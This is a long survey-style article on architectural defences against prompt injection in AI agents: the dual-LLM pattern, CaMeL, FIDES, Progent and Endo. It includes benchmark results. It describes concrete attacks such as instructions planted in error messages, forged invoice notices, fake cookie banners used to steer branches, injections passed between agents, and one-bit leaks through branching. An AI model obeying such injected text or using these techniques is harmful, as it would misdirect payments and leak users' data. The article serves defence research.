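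Anthropic also commissioned a test of Claude Code, its programming agent, in "auto mode", where a separate model reviews each action before it runs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's newest models. This is the strongest result so far, but it is partly due to the reviewing model. Even if the attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, zero successes in 720 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker would almost certainly succeed at least once in a thousand attempts.

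In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. The agent downloaded an archive and ran code that loaded a malicious file from it. Willison acknowledges that this was not prompt injection in the usual sense, because the model never obeyed a hidden instruction. Training a model to ignore hidden instructions would therefore not have prevented the attack.

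Coding agents also have to act on some of the text they receive from outside. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) put malicious instructions into the error messages of a service the agent was using. These attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time against OpenAI's Codex and 58.7% against Claude Code. In a separate test with GPT-5.4-mini, the researchers delivered the same text in three ways. The attack succeeded 8.9% of the time in an ordinary file, 35.6% in a log, and 93.3% in an error message that answered the agent's own action.

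Labeling text as "tool output" does not solve this, because an agent repairing a program needs to follow genuine advice in error messages. General warnings about malicious instructions did little to stop the attacks. Strict rules against particular operations stopped many more, but they made the agents refuse a lot of legitimate work.

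## CaMeL: planning from the user's request and tracking where data came from

With either delimiters or training, a single model still reads untrusted text while it has access to the user's tools. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. The privileged model can use tools but sees only what the user types. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools, and the design assumes that an attacker may control all of its output. An ordinary program, called the controller, passes data between the two models.

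Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as `$VAR1` without showing that model the contents. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as `$VAR2`. On the privileged model's instruction, the controller displays `$VAR2` to the user. If the email contains an order to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything.

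The controller may show the privileged model the quarantined model's answer only if the controller can check that answer first, for example when it must come from a fixed list of categories. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake in handling text can undo its protection. It also treats whatever the user types as trusted, including text that a stranger has persuaded the user to paste in.

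The design had another gap, which Willison had not noticed. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, described the gap and introduced a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025) quotes the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model can plan the steps without reading the notes, but the quarantined model has to extract the address. An instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The controller then follows the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

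### Sending Bob his document

CaMeL keeps the two models but has the privileged one, the planner, write its whole plan as a program before the system reads any outside text. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

```
notes   = find_notes("last meeting")
name    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
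file    = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

The program is written in a restricted form of Python, which DeepMind chose because language models already write Python well. A custom interpreter runs it and attaches labels to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of label. Sources record where a value came from, and Readers list who may see it. The interpreter also tracks which values the program used to compute others, so it treats `address` as coming from the notes even though a model wrote it out.

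Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that examines the arguments and their labels and then allows or denies the call. One policy, for example, denies a password change unless the new password came from a trusted source. Suppose the policy for `send_email` lets a file go only to people on its Readers list:

| Step | Honest notes | Notes with an injection |
|---|---|---|
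| Extract the document's name | Budget draft | Budget draft |
| Extract the address | Bob's | The attacker's |
| Fetch the document | Readers: the user and Bob | Readers: the user and Bob |
| Send the email | Allowed | Denied |

The injection changes a value but can't add a step. The interpreter stops the bad value just before it does harm, without anyone having to judge whether the notes look suspicious.

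The outcome depends on the Readers list, though. If the attacker changes the document's name instead of the address, and Bob is allowed to read the wrong file, he receives it. If Bob requested the document because he had no access to it, he is not on the list, and the policy denies the legitimate request as well. The system can ask the user to approve the email, but then the user has to notice if the address is wrong.

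CaMeL's interpreter runs a program that comes from the user's own request and guards against the data that passes through it, whereas Caja confined a program written by a stranger.

### Labels are not object capabilities

CaMeL is short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", but its capabilities are labels on data. An object capability for the mail function lets the code holding it send mail, while a label on Bob's address doesn't authorize anything by itself. The interpreter can call all the tools, and policies determine from the labels whether each call is allowed. This makes CaMeL a reference monitor, and its safety depends on the policies being right.

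The quarantined model is closer to the object-capability idea. It has no reference to any tool, so even if an attacker manipulates it, it can only return a value.

CaMeL's labels let its interpreter determine that the user chose to send an email and that the address came from the notes. An object capability, such as a reference to the mail function, doesn't record who decided to use it.

### AgentDojo results

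Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. It plants injections in the data the agent reads. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL with OpenAI's o3 model solved 77% of the tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent. No injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

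The threat model leaves out attacks that only change the text a user reads, such as an email that makes the quarantined model write a false summary. AgentDojo's attacks are also older than CaMeL, so the test doesn't show what an attacker who knew the design could do. The stronger argument for CaMeL is that the planner finishes before the untrusted text arrives, so no wording in it can change the plan.

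A weaker planner solves far fewer tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on the same 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. It completed 49. In 22 other cases, the plan didn't do what the user had asked. In 17 more, both CaMeL's policies and the researchers' own checker blocked the plan. A real system might have asked the user to approve some of those 17 plans, but all of them were false alarms in the sense that nobody was attacking.

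Splitting the work between the models can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it. The company that runs the planner would then see the user's request but none of the user's mail.

### Writing the policies

Debenedetti and colleagues say in their paper that prompt injection is still not solved. Somebody has to write and update the policies, and users have to approve the calls that the policies leave open. Willison expects people who see many such requests to start approving everything. He mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. He is also nervous about asking ordinary users to think about policies, because he still finds Amazon's access rules confusing after two decades working on application security.

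A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, but an agent's purpose changes with every request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs to open that page and write in one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but its context may contain text from strangers that could influence the choice of permissions. Clearing the context first is safe but discards what the agent has learned.

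The labels must also be correct. Narisetty and colleagues point out that every such scheme relies on something to determine where each piece of data came from. If a user pastes in a stranger's text, the system labels it as the user's own. The deployed version of FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, treats unlabeled data as trusted.

### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about the whole plan, such as "if the agent opens a security ticket, it must eventually close it or pass it on". CaMeL also checks each call only when the plan reaches it. If the last step needs an approval that the plan never requests, CaMeL may do an hour's work before refusing.

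Nikolaou and colleagues take advantage of the fact that the plan is a program. Their system, CaMeLoT, converts it into a diagram of states and possible next steps, then uses a model checker, a program that examines every path through such a diagram. They write the ticket rule as:

```
AG( create_ticket  ⇒  AF( resolve_ticket ∨ escalate_ticket ) )
```

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path". If a plan breaks the rule, the model checker returns the path that breaks it, and the planner uses that path to repair the program. This happens before the system calls any tools.

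CaMeLoT caught all seven faulty plans in a test based on a company's security team, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL could not express, so the result mainly confirms that CaMeLoT works. CaMeLoT can check 22 of 28 CaMeL policies. Most of the other six depend on facts known only when the program runs, such as who has access to a file at that moment, so CaMeL still has to check those.

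### When the email decides the steps

CaMeL can summarize Anna's email, but it has trouble with a request to do whatever Anna asks, because the planner would have to write down steps from an email it isn't allowed to read. The CaMeL team knew of this problem, which the blog post *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* (2026) calls the "data requires action" failure.

A planner can write branches in advance, such as "if the email contains a meeting request, create a calendar event". The email then influences which branch runs, but it can't add a new one.

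Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, call a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response solve it whatever the data contain, and data dependent otherwise. By their count, 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks are data dependent, compared with 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following the instructions in it.

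Not all such tasks are dangerous. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is summarizing a GitLab issue, reads that it depends on another issue, and decides to summarize both. A prompt injection also makes an agent change its task because of something it read, but here the change helps the user. They compare this to a web page that loads more JavaScript while it runs. The difference is that a browser can identify where each script came from, while an agent often can't reliably tell who wrote an instruction.

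### FIDES: labels inside the planning loop

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, handles more of these tasks by letting the planner read part of each tool call's result before it chooses the next step.

FIDES gives every message and value one label for trust and another for secrecy. When it combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. If either document is untrusted, so is the text.

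The conversation with the planner has a label too. Once the planner has read an untrusted email, everything it proposes is untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as payments. To keep the agent useful, FIDES replaces untrusted parts of a tool's result with variable names, as in Willison's design, but leaves the trusted parts visible. The planner can see the date and amount of a bank transfer, for example, but not the sender's message.

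FIDES can also reveal a little of the hidden text. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

1. The planner fetches the emails and receives only variable names.
2. It asks a quarantined model whether any of them requests a meeting, and specifies that the answer must be yes or no.
3. It looks at the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, it has the quarantined model put the details into another variable, and passes that to the calendar.

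The software forces the quarantined model's answer into the required form, so an attacker can influence the planner by only one bit. A policy can allow that risk because a yes or no can't contain an instruction. The attacker can still cause a false yes and choose the details of the meeting.

Longer answers are riskier. One proposal for coding agents would let them see only the method names from outside documentation, with at most 30 characters each. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, wonders whether a name like `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()` could still cause havoc. (`rm -rf` is a command that deletes files.)

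Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary planner let 152 injections succeed. FIDES let through 21 when its policies were off, because the planner could still choose to read hidden text, and none when they were on. The table shows the percentage of tasks each planner completed without attacks:

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
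| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding text recovered some of the performance lost to the policies, except in travel, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably lose less performance.

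The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. The zero therefore shows that FIDES enforces its labels correctly, but not that a company could label its own data correctly without knowing where the attacks would come from. The researchers also left the restricted yes-or-no answers out of the test because few AgentDojo tasks needed them.

### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

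Some agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. They normally look again after every action, which exposes the planner to whatever is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents. Before the agent looks at the screen, the planner writes a program that covers everything that might happen.

The program first has a quarantined model describe the screen. Then it has a quarantined model compare the description with an expected situation, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and answer true or false. The interpreter uses that answer to choose a branch. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. About half of each program was fallbacks that didn't run.

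On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. That is a large loss, but it is surprising that planning without seeing the screen works at all. The researchers explain that although screens vary endlessly, the situations that matter, such as a login page or a cookie banner, are fairly predictable.

An attacker can exploit the same predictability. Most plans for browsing the web include a branch that closes cookie banners. An advertiser can put a fake cookie banner in an ad, and the agent will click it and land on the advertiser's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker makes the quarantined model choose the wrong branch or the wrong place to click, without adding a step to the plan.

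CaMeL's policies are little help here because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. A policy for `send_email` can check the recipient, but `click(x, y)` might close a banner, delete a file or buy something. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure, and asking a second model to confirm the first one's answer. They also attacked the first check by putting the fake banner into the page's structure, and the second by altering pixels in an advertisement so that the first model's answer looked plausible to the second model.

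### Agents that give orders to other agents

CaMeL protects one agent, but companies increasingly connect several. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. An orchestrator took the user's request, a second agent searched a database, and a third sent messages. The user asked the system to summarize all job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack.

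The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The first two agents treated it as data, and their programs didn't change. But the orchestrator's program gave the third agent its orders by joining text:

```
notification_agent(f"Send this summary to Julie via Slack: {summary}")
```

The third agent treated the whole sentence as a request from its user. Its planner read the injected instruction and wrote a program that sent the Slack message and then the email.

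Mixing untrusted values into the instructions one agent sends another repeats the mistake behind SQL injection, and the fix resembles a parameterized query. In multi-CaMeL, a new version of CaMeL, the sending agent passes a trusted instruction and, separately, the untrusted values with their labels. The receiving agent's planner reads only the instruction.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran its own CaMeL, and never with multi-CaMeL. Although the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the gap, Peters-Gill and colleagues prove, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, that it exists in any hierarchy where two or more agents each run their own CaMeL and a tool returns untrusted data. They switched off CaMeL's policies in all these tests. A policy on the recipient might have stopped the email to the outside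 address, even though the third agent's plan was already corrupt.

### Leaks through decisions

Labels stay with data when a program copies it, but they may not carry over to a value the program chooses based on that data. Suppose a program asks the quarantined model a yes-or-no question about the user's private notes, then sends a stranger 1 for yes or 0 for no. Both numbers are constants in the program and contain nothing private, so the policy allows the program to send either. But an injection can make the answer depend on a secret in the notes, and the stranger then learns one bit of that secret.

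In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proves that an agent with labels like those of CaMeL's normal mode leaks in this way. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to close this channel by making a value inherit labels from the conditions that led to it, but Dongol has not yet modelled that mode. FIDES deliberately leaves the channel open. Costa and colleagues argue that closing it would forbid almost every publicly visible action after the agent reads something secret.

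Proofs like Dongol's need a definition of a leak. Under the classic definition, noninterference, nothing an attacker sees may depend on the user's secrets. This is too strict for a useful assistant. If Alice wants her assistant to answer any meeting request with her free times, it has to disclose part of her calendar to strangers.

Dongol therefore compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. The reference agent has the same plan and the same reference monitor, but its model never obeys outside text. An agent leaks a pair of possible secrets if some input from the attacker makes the attacker see different things depending on which secret is the real one. The agent is relatively secure if

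```
leaks(real agent) ⊆ leaks(reference agent)
```

Suppose a stranger emails Alice with instructions for her assistant to send back her calendar. An assistant that obeys is still relatively secure, because the stranger could have learned the same thing with an honest meeting request. It is no longer relatively secure if the email also gets it to send a password-reset code, because no meeting request would make the reference agent reveal the code.

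Dongol's main theorem is about a fence that takes tools away from the agent when it first reads untrusted text. If the fence covers every tool that an injection could make the agent call, and never gives one back, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single call, that when the model follows an injection doesn't depend on the secrets, and that the attacker learns nothing from when messages arrive. A fence that comes after the first untrusted read is too late, because the model may already have followed an injection.

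Dongol proved verdicts for 25 small agents with the help of Claude and had every proof checked by Isabelle/HOL, a program for verifying mathematics. Three of the agents use Willison's two-model pattern:

| Design | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Two models without labels | Leaks, because the quarantined model can copy private notes into an answer that the plan sends |
| Two models with labels and a check on every message | Secure, but also refuses the honest reply |
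| The same, with a plan that branches on the quarantined model's answer | Leaks through the choice of branch |

The second verdict changes if the attacker can see which messages the monitor refused, because a refused message may contain the secret.

Relative security doesn't measure usefulness. A monitor that denied every call would satisfy it, since the reference agent would be equally unable to act. The definition also covers only leaks, so an injection that empties the inbox without revealing anything doesn't violate it. It can also be too permissive. Suppose an assistant tells anyone whether their guess at a secret number is right. For any two numbers, some guess tells them apart, so the reference agent can already reveal the difference between them, and the definition accepts an injection that sends out the number itself. Dongol offers a stricter version that rejects this injection by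 requiring that the reference agent's input not depend on the secret.

These results do not apply to an agent whose model chooses each call as it goes. Such an agent makes no plan before it reads the untrusted text, so there is no reference agent to compare it with.

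## Progent: checking every tool call against a rule

CaMeL needs a planner that writes its whole program before reading any outside text. Many agents choose each tool call after seeing the result of the last one, and their developers may not want to rebuild them. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent as it is and sits between the agent and its tools, where it checks every tool call against a list of rules.

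Each rule names one tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule can limit payments to certain accounts or require a file name to match a pattern. Progent applies the rules that forbid a call before those that allow it, and it blocks any call that no rule matches. Like Caja's list of permitted features, this default covers dangers that the people writing the rules never thought of. The agent normally gets an error message explaining the refusal and carries on with the task, but a rule can instead tell Progent to stop the agent or ask the user.

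Developers can add Progent to an agent with a few lines of code. Users who can't change the code can run Progent as a proxy by replacing the addresses of the agent's model and tool servers with the proxy's address. The proxy can't see tools built into the agent, so it doesn't protect those.

### Reading the invoices and paying one

Suppose a company's assistant can list and read files, send email and send money. An employee asks it to read the March invoices and pay the one from Harbour Print. The company has a fixed rule for payments, and a model writes the rest from the employee's request. In simplified notation:

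```
Company's rule:
forbid send_money when not (to in SUPPLIERS) or amount > 500

Rules for this task:
allow list_files when folder = "invoices/march"
allow read_file  when path matches "^invoices/march/[a-z0-9-]+\.pdf$"
```

The task rules don't allow a payment yet, because the request gives neither the account nor the amount. After the assistant has read the invoice, the model proposes another rule:

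```
allow send_money when to = "HARBOUR-0417" and amount = 240
```

Progent then treats the assistant's possible calls as follows:

| Tool call | Result |
|---|---|
| Read `invoices/march/harbour.pdf` | Allowed |
| Read `contracts/salaries.pdf` | Blocked, because no rule matches |
| Email the invoices to a stranger | Blocked, because no rule matches |
| Pay Harbour Print €240 | Blocked until someone approves the new rule |
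| Pay a stranger €240 | Blocked by the company's rule, whatever anyone approves |

A small mistake in a rule can let through a call that the rule was meant to block. If the pattern for file names were just `invoices/march/.*`, it would also match `invoices/march/../../contracts/salaries.pdf`. Many file systems read `..` as "go up one folder", so the assistant could open the salary file. The same kind of mismatch, between how a checker interprets text and how the system that uses the text interprets it, broke Caja.

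Even correct rules leave some attacks open. A forged invoice could name another genuine supplier, or ask for €480 instead of €240. Progent's rules also can't count calls, so the assistant can pay the same invoice twice unless the model removes the payment rule after the first payment.

### Widening and narrowing the rules

Progent checks each tool call against the rules without using a model, so an injection can't change how the rules are applied. But it might cause the model that writes the rules to change them.

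Shi and colleagues guard against this in two steps. After a tool call, a model first decides whether new rules might be necessary, using the user's request and the call but not the result, which may contain an injection. If it decides they might be, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy (a complete list of rules).

Progent then compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ is a narrowing when

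```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

Progent uses an SMT solver to look for a call that the new policy P′ allows and the current policy P blocks. An SMT solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. If it finds no such call, Progent applies P′ automatically. Otherwise P′ is an expansion, and somebody has to approve it. An injection therefore can't give the agent new powers without approval.

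How much protection this gives depends on the first policy. The payment rule for Harbour Print expands that policy, so someone gets a chance to check the account. If the first policy had allowed payments of up to €500 to any supplier, the same rule would have narrowed it. The employee would have had one fewer request to approve, but a forged invoice could have determined which supplier was paid without anyone being asked.

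### Results on AgentDojo and ASB

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o running the agent and writing the rules, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining ASB attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed, and rules written by people stopped all of them.

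In these tests Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the results don't measure the protection that approvals add. The low rates mostly show that GPT-4o wrote tight rules and that the benchmarks' injections rarely led it to loosen them.

When Shi and colleagues had Progent keep its first policy throughout each AgentDojo task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. Denying every expansion of the policy was safer than approving every one, and having a careful human review the expansions brought the rate to zero. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

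The researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but real hotel. Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the calls a task needs, and it doesn't check the text an agent writes to its user.

### Attackers who know about Progent

Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks, including injected instructions for the rule-writing model to allow the attacker's tool. The attacks raised the success rate only slightly, even though Progent again approved every expansion.

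In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both agent and rule writer. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious call as a necessary step that the user had already authorised. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over three runs:

| Suite | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
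| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The test was very small, using only the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites. In one of those suites, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so its results can't show whether Progent helps. The drop in the Slack suite amounts to fewer than three attacks per run. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their polite wording made the agent itself less likely to obey, so the adaptive attack may have been weak.

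The Progent paper tests only one adaptive template. It does not use the model's internal calculations to optimise the injection, as the strongest attacks on StruQ did. It also does not test an attack, such as a forged invoice, that uses only tools the policy already allows, which seems the most natural way to attack Progent.

In this test, the agent also completed fewer tasks under attack with Progent (27.1%) than without it (45.2%), and it needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

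*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a larger test. It had a model rewrite each injection up to six times, with only the success rates of earlier versions as feedback. On GPT-4o-mini, rewriting raised the attack success rate against PIGuard, an injection detector, from 0% to 28.0%. Against Progent, the rate went from 8.2% to 7.7%, and it was even lower on the four other models.

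In one of their examples, a user asks a banking agent to pay a bill, and an attacker adds a notice to the bill saying that the payee's account has changed. Nothing in the notice reads like an order to the agent, so PIGuard let it through and GPT-4o-mini paid the attacker. With Progent, the model that updates the rules would have to read the same notice and decide whether to allow the new account.

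Ma and colleagues optimised their attacks against a cheaper rule-writing model than the one used in the final test, so an attacker who could optimise against the tested model might do better. Still, Progent has resisted attacks far better than the delimiters, trained models and detectors, which adaptive attacks broke in most cases.

### When the task changes along the way

AgentDojo may also make Progent look better than it is, because an agent can plan most of the benchmark's tasks from the user's request alone. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan. Each task also contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, when a payment exceeds $500, the bank emails a one-time code that the agent has to find before it can pay. A policy written from the words "pay this invoice" might not let the agent open the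 mailbox.

The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and offer the agent more tools. Progent still stopped most attacks, but the agents could hardly do their work:

| Model | Tasks completed without attack: no defence / Progent | Successful attacks: no defence / Progent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 6.7% | 37.8% / 1.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% / 15.0% | 5.0% / 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% / 16.7% | 0.9% / 0.2% |
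| Kimi-K2.5 | 71.7% / 28.3% | 11.7% / 0.2% |

Li and colleagues found that Progent's rule writer had trouble choosing the right permissions from a large set of tools. Its mistakes accumulated during long tasks until the policy blocked almost everything useful.

Progent did Claude Sonnet 4.5 far more harm than good. It lowered the model's task completion rate by 55 percentage points to stop attacks that succeeded less than 1% of the time. The benefit would be larger against a skilled attacker, because the attacks tested used an old, fixed template. None of these models is current, and newer ones may write better rules. CaMeL did even worse on AgentDyn, completing no tasks with any of the twelve models.

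### Nagra, Karp and Laurie on judging messages

In early 2026, several veterans of capability research discussed a similar design on a mailing list. Alan Karp, in *Relevant to Jas's comments on my idea for AI agent safety* (2026), proposed a proxy that handles all of an agent's communication. The proxy holds the agent's passwords and keys, and signs a request only if the request satisfies the user's policy.

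Jasvir Nagra, one of Caja's core engineers, objected that the proxy checks calls too late. He compared it to a web application firewall, which searches requests to a website for patterns such as `<script`. The firewall can inspect only the bytes, not what the site will do with them, so attackers can evade it by encoding their scripts differently, and it also blocks harmless requests. Once a system has to screen messages this way, Nagra wrote, "you've already lost". In a capability system, safety comes from which capabilities the program was given.

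Karp asked Nagra how his proxy differed from a membrane. Nagra agreed that a proxy can work as a membrane and admitted that he was struggling to explain the difference. Karp then said that a proxy can limit an agent's permissions by holding the real capabilities and giving the agent restricted versions, but that it is harder to limit what the agent does with data it has already read.

Ben Laurie, who had led the Caja team, asked how the proxy would notice that an agent was sending out private data. Karp said that companies mark documents as confidential. Laurie replied that the agent might send facts extracted from such a document instead of the document itself. Karp conceded that detecting this would be hard, but argued that it would be hopeless if agents communicated directly.

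Progent's payment rule avoids most of Nagra's objection because it compares the account with one that somebody has already approved, instead of trying to detect malicious payments. This is close to giving the agent a capability to pay one supplier one amount. But a rule for `send_email` can fix only the recipient. Progent can only check the body of the message against patterns, so it has the same limitation there as the firewall.

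Laurie's question is also a problem for Progent. If the assistant may read the salary file and email the accountant, no pattern will reliably recognise a sentence that mentions the director's pay. Labels that follow the data, as in CaMeL, would at least record that the sentence came from a confidential file.

Nagra's objection applies even more to Progent's rule updates. When the model reads an invoice and proposes a rule for a new account, it judges from the text alone whether the agent should get more power.

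Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue for deciding authorization at each tool call, because a credential issued at the start usually covers far more than the task. This is compatible with Nagra's view if the system grants narrow permissions in advance and enforces them at every call. Surapani and colleagues add that the check should establish both who delegated the authority and whether the content that prompted the action is entitled to use it. Progent's rules cover the first but don't record where a tool call's arguments came from.

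### Who writes the rules

A company can write rules that apply to every task, such as the limit on payments, but it can't write a separate policy for every request an employee might make. Progent includes tools for finding errors and overlapping conditions, but handwritten rules still contain mistakes, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out.

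A model can write rules for each request, but the request often leaves out what the rules need. Ma and colleagues sorted 57 of AgentDojo's user tasks by how much the user had specified:

- In 17, the request settles the action and all its details, as in "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street".
- In 36, the request names the action, but the agent has to look up a detail, such as the payee on a bill.
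- In 4, the user leaves the action itself open, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list.

So a tight policy based only on trusted text is possible for fewer than a third of these tasks. For the rest, somebody has to allow too much at the start or extend the policy after the agent has read outside text. LavaMoat, by contrast, generates its policies by analysing code before it runs.

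Asking the user to approve each extension brings back the problem of users who approve everything. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. But many of those requests were probably legitimate.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) proposes hiding a risky tool from the model until trusted evidence shows that the user has authorised it. The assistant would not see `send_money` until the employee had confirmed a payment. The confirmation has to come from the user or a trusted check, never from the text of an invoice. In the paper's tests, the defence failed when injected text could forge the confirmation. The defence also doesn't check the tool's arguments, so the assistant could still send an authorised payment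 to the wrong account. To prevent that, a rule like Progent's would have to specify the account as well.

Parkinson and colleagues want agents to help limit their own power. They cite a study in which six of eleven agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. Under their proposal, an agent starts with few permissions and borrows others for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Each loan uses part of a budget, and more powerful permissions use more of it. The agent can see how much each permission uses when it plans, and can return permissions it no longer needs. They haven't tested the idea, and they acknowledge that an agent has no natural reason to save its budget.

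They also propose that an agent could never have all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or send something outside within one session. This limit would still apply after the agent gave back a permission, because what it had read would remain in its context. Progent's rules apply to each call separately and can't express such a limit. But if the invoices count as both untrusted and sensitive, the limit would also stop the assistant from paying Harbour Print.

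## Endo Familiar: handing an agent object references instead of credentials

Nagra objected to Karp's proxy, arguing that safety should come from the capabilities a program receives, not from screening its messages afterwards. The Endo Familiar, a 2026 prototype, applies this principle to an AI agent. The developers of Endo, the project that maintains SES, built it on Hardened JavaScript, where lockdown and compartments prevent a program from reaching anything its host hasn't supplied. They want people to be able to combine software components "written by strangers", which in the Familiar include programs a model has just written.

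Most assistants work with credentials, such as an access token for a whole mail account. A credential is text, so if the model can see it, a prompt injection can make the model copy it into a message, and the recipient can then use the account from anywhere. The model can't leak a live object reference this way, because the reference isn't text. It can write "project folder" in a message, but those words give the recipient no access to the folder.

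### One document, then one folder

In the demonstration, the agent starts with read access to one document. It then receives a folder and can work with the files inside, but it can't reach the parent folder. With Progent, a careless file name pattern could allow a path containing `..` that leads to the salary file. The folder object's developers must guard against similar mistakes, because the object is built on an ordinary directory, where `..` and symbolic links lead elsewhere. But they have to get this right only once, while Progent needs new patterns for each task.

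The agent next writes a program that makes a read-only view of the folder, and gets that narrower view back. A simplified program of this kind might be:

```
harden({
  list: ()     => folder.list(),
  read: (name) => folder.readText(name)
});
```

This is attenuation, because the program holds the folder but whoever receives its result can only list and read files. If the program also offered `open: (name) => folder.open(name)` for subfolders, and `open` returned an ordinary folder object, the holder of the "read-only" view could write to every subfolder. To prevent this, the program would have to wrap each subfolder as well, as a membrane does.

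Kris Kowal, who leads the project, planned to show users such programs before they run. In *Create Endo AI Agent Capp*, he proposed turning the model's code into requests to evaluate it. Few users could judge the code, but they don't have to if the request also shows which references the program will receive. A program that receives only the folder can at worst misuse that folder, even if the model has disguised the program's purpose. An approved shell command, by contrast, normally runs with all of the user's authority.

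An agent that holds both the folder and the read-only view can still write to the files through the folder. The view protects the files when the user takes the folder back, or when the agent passes only the view to a second agent that just needs to search them.

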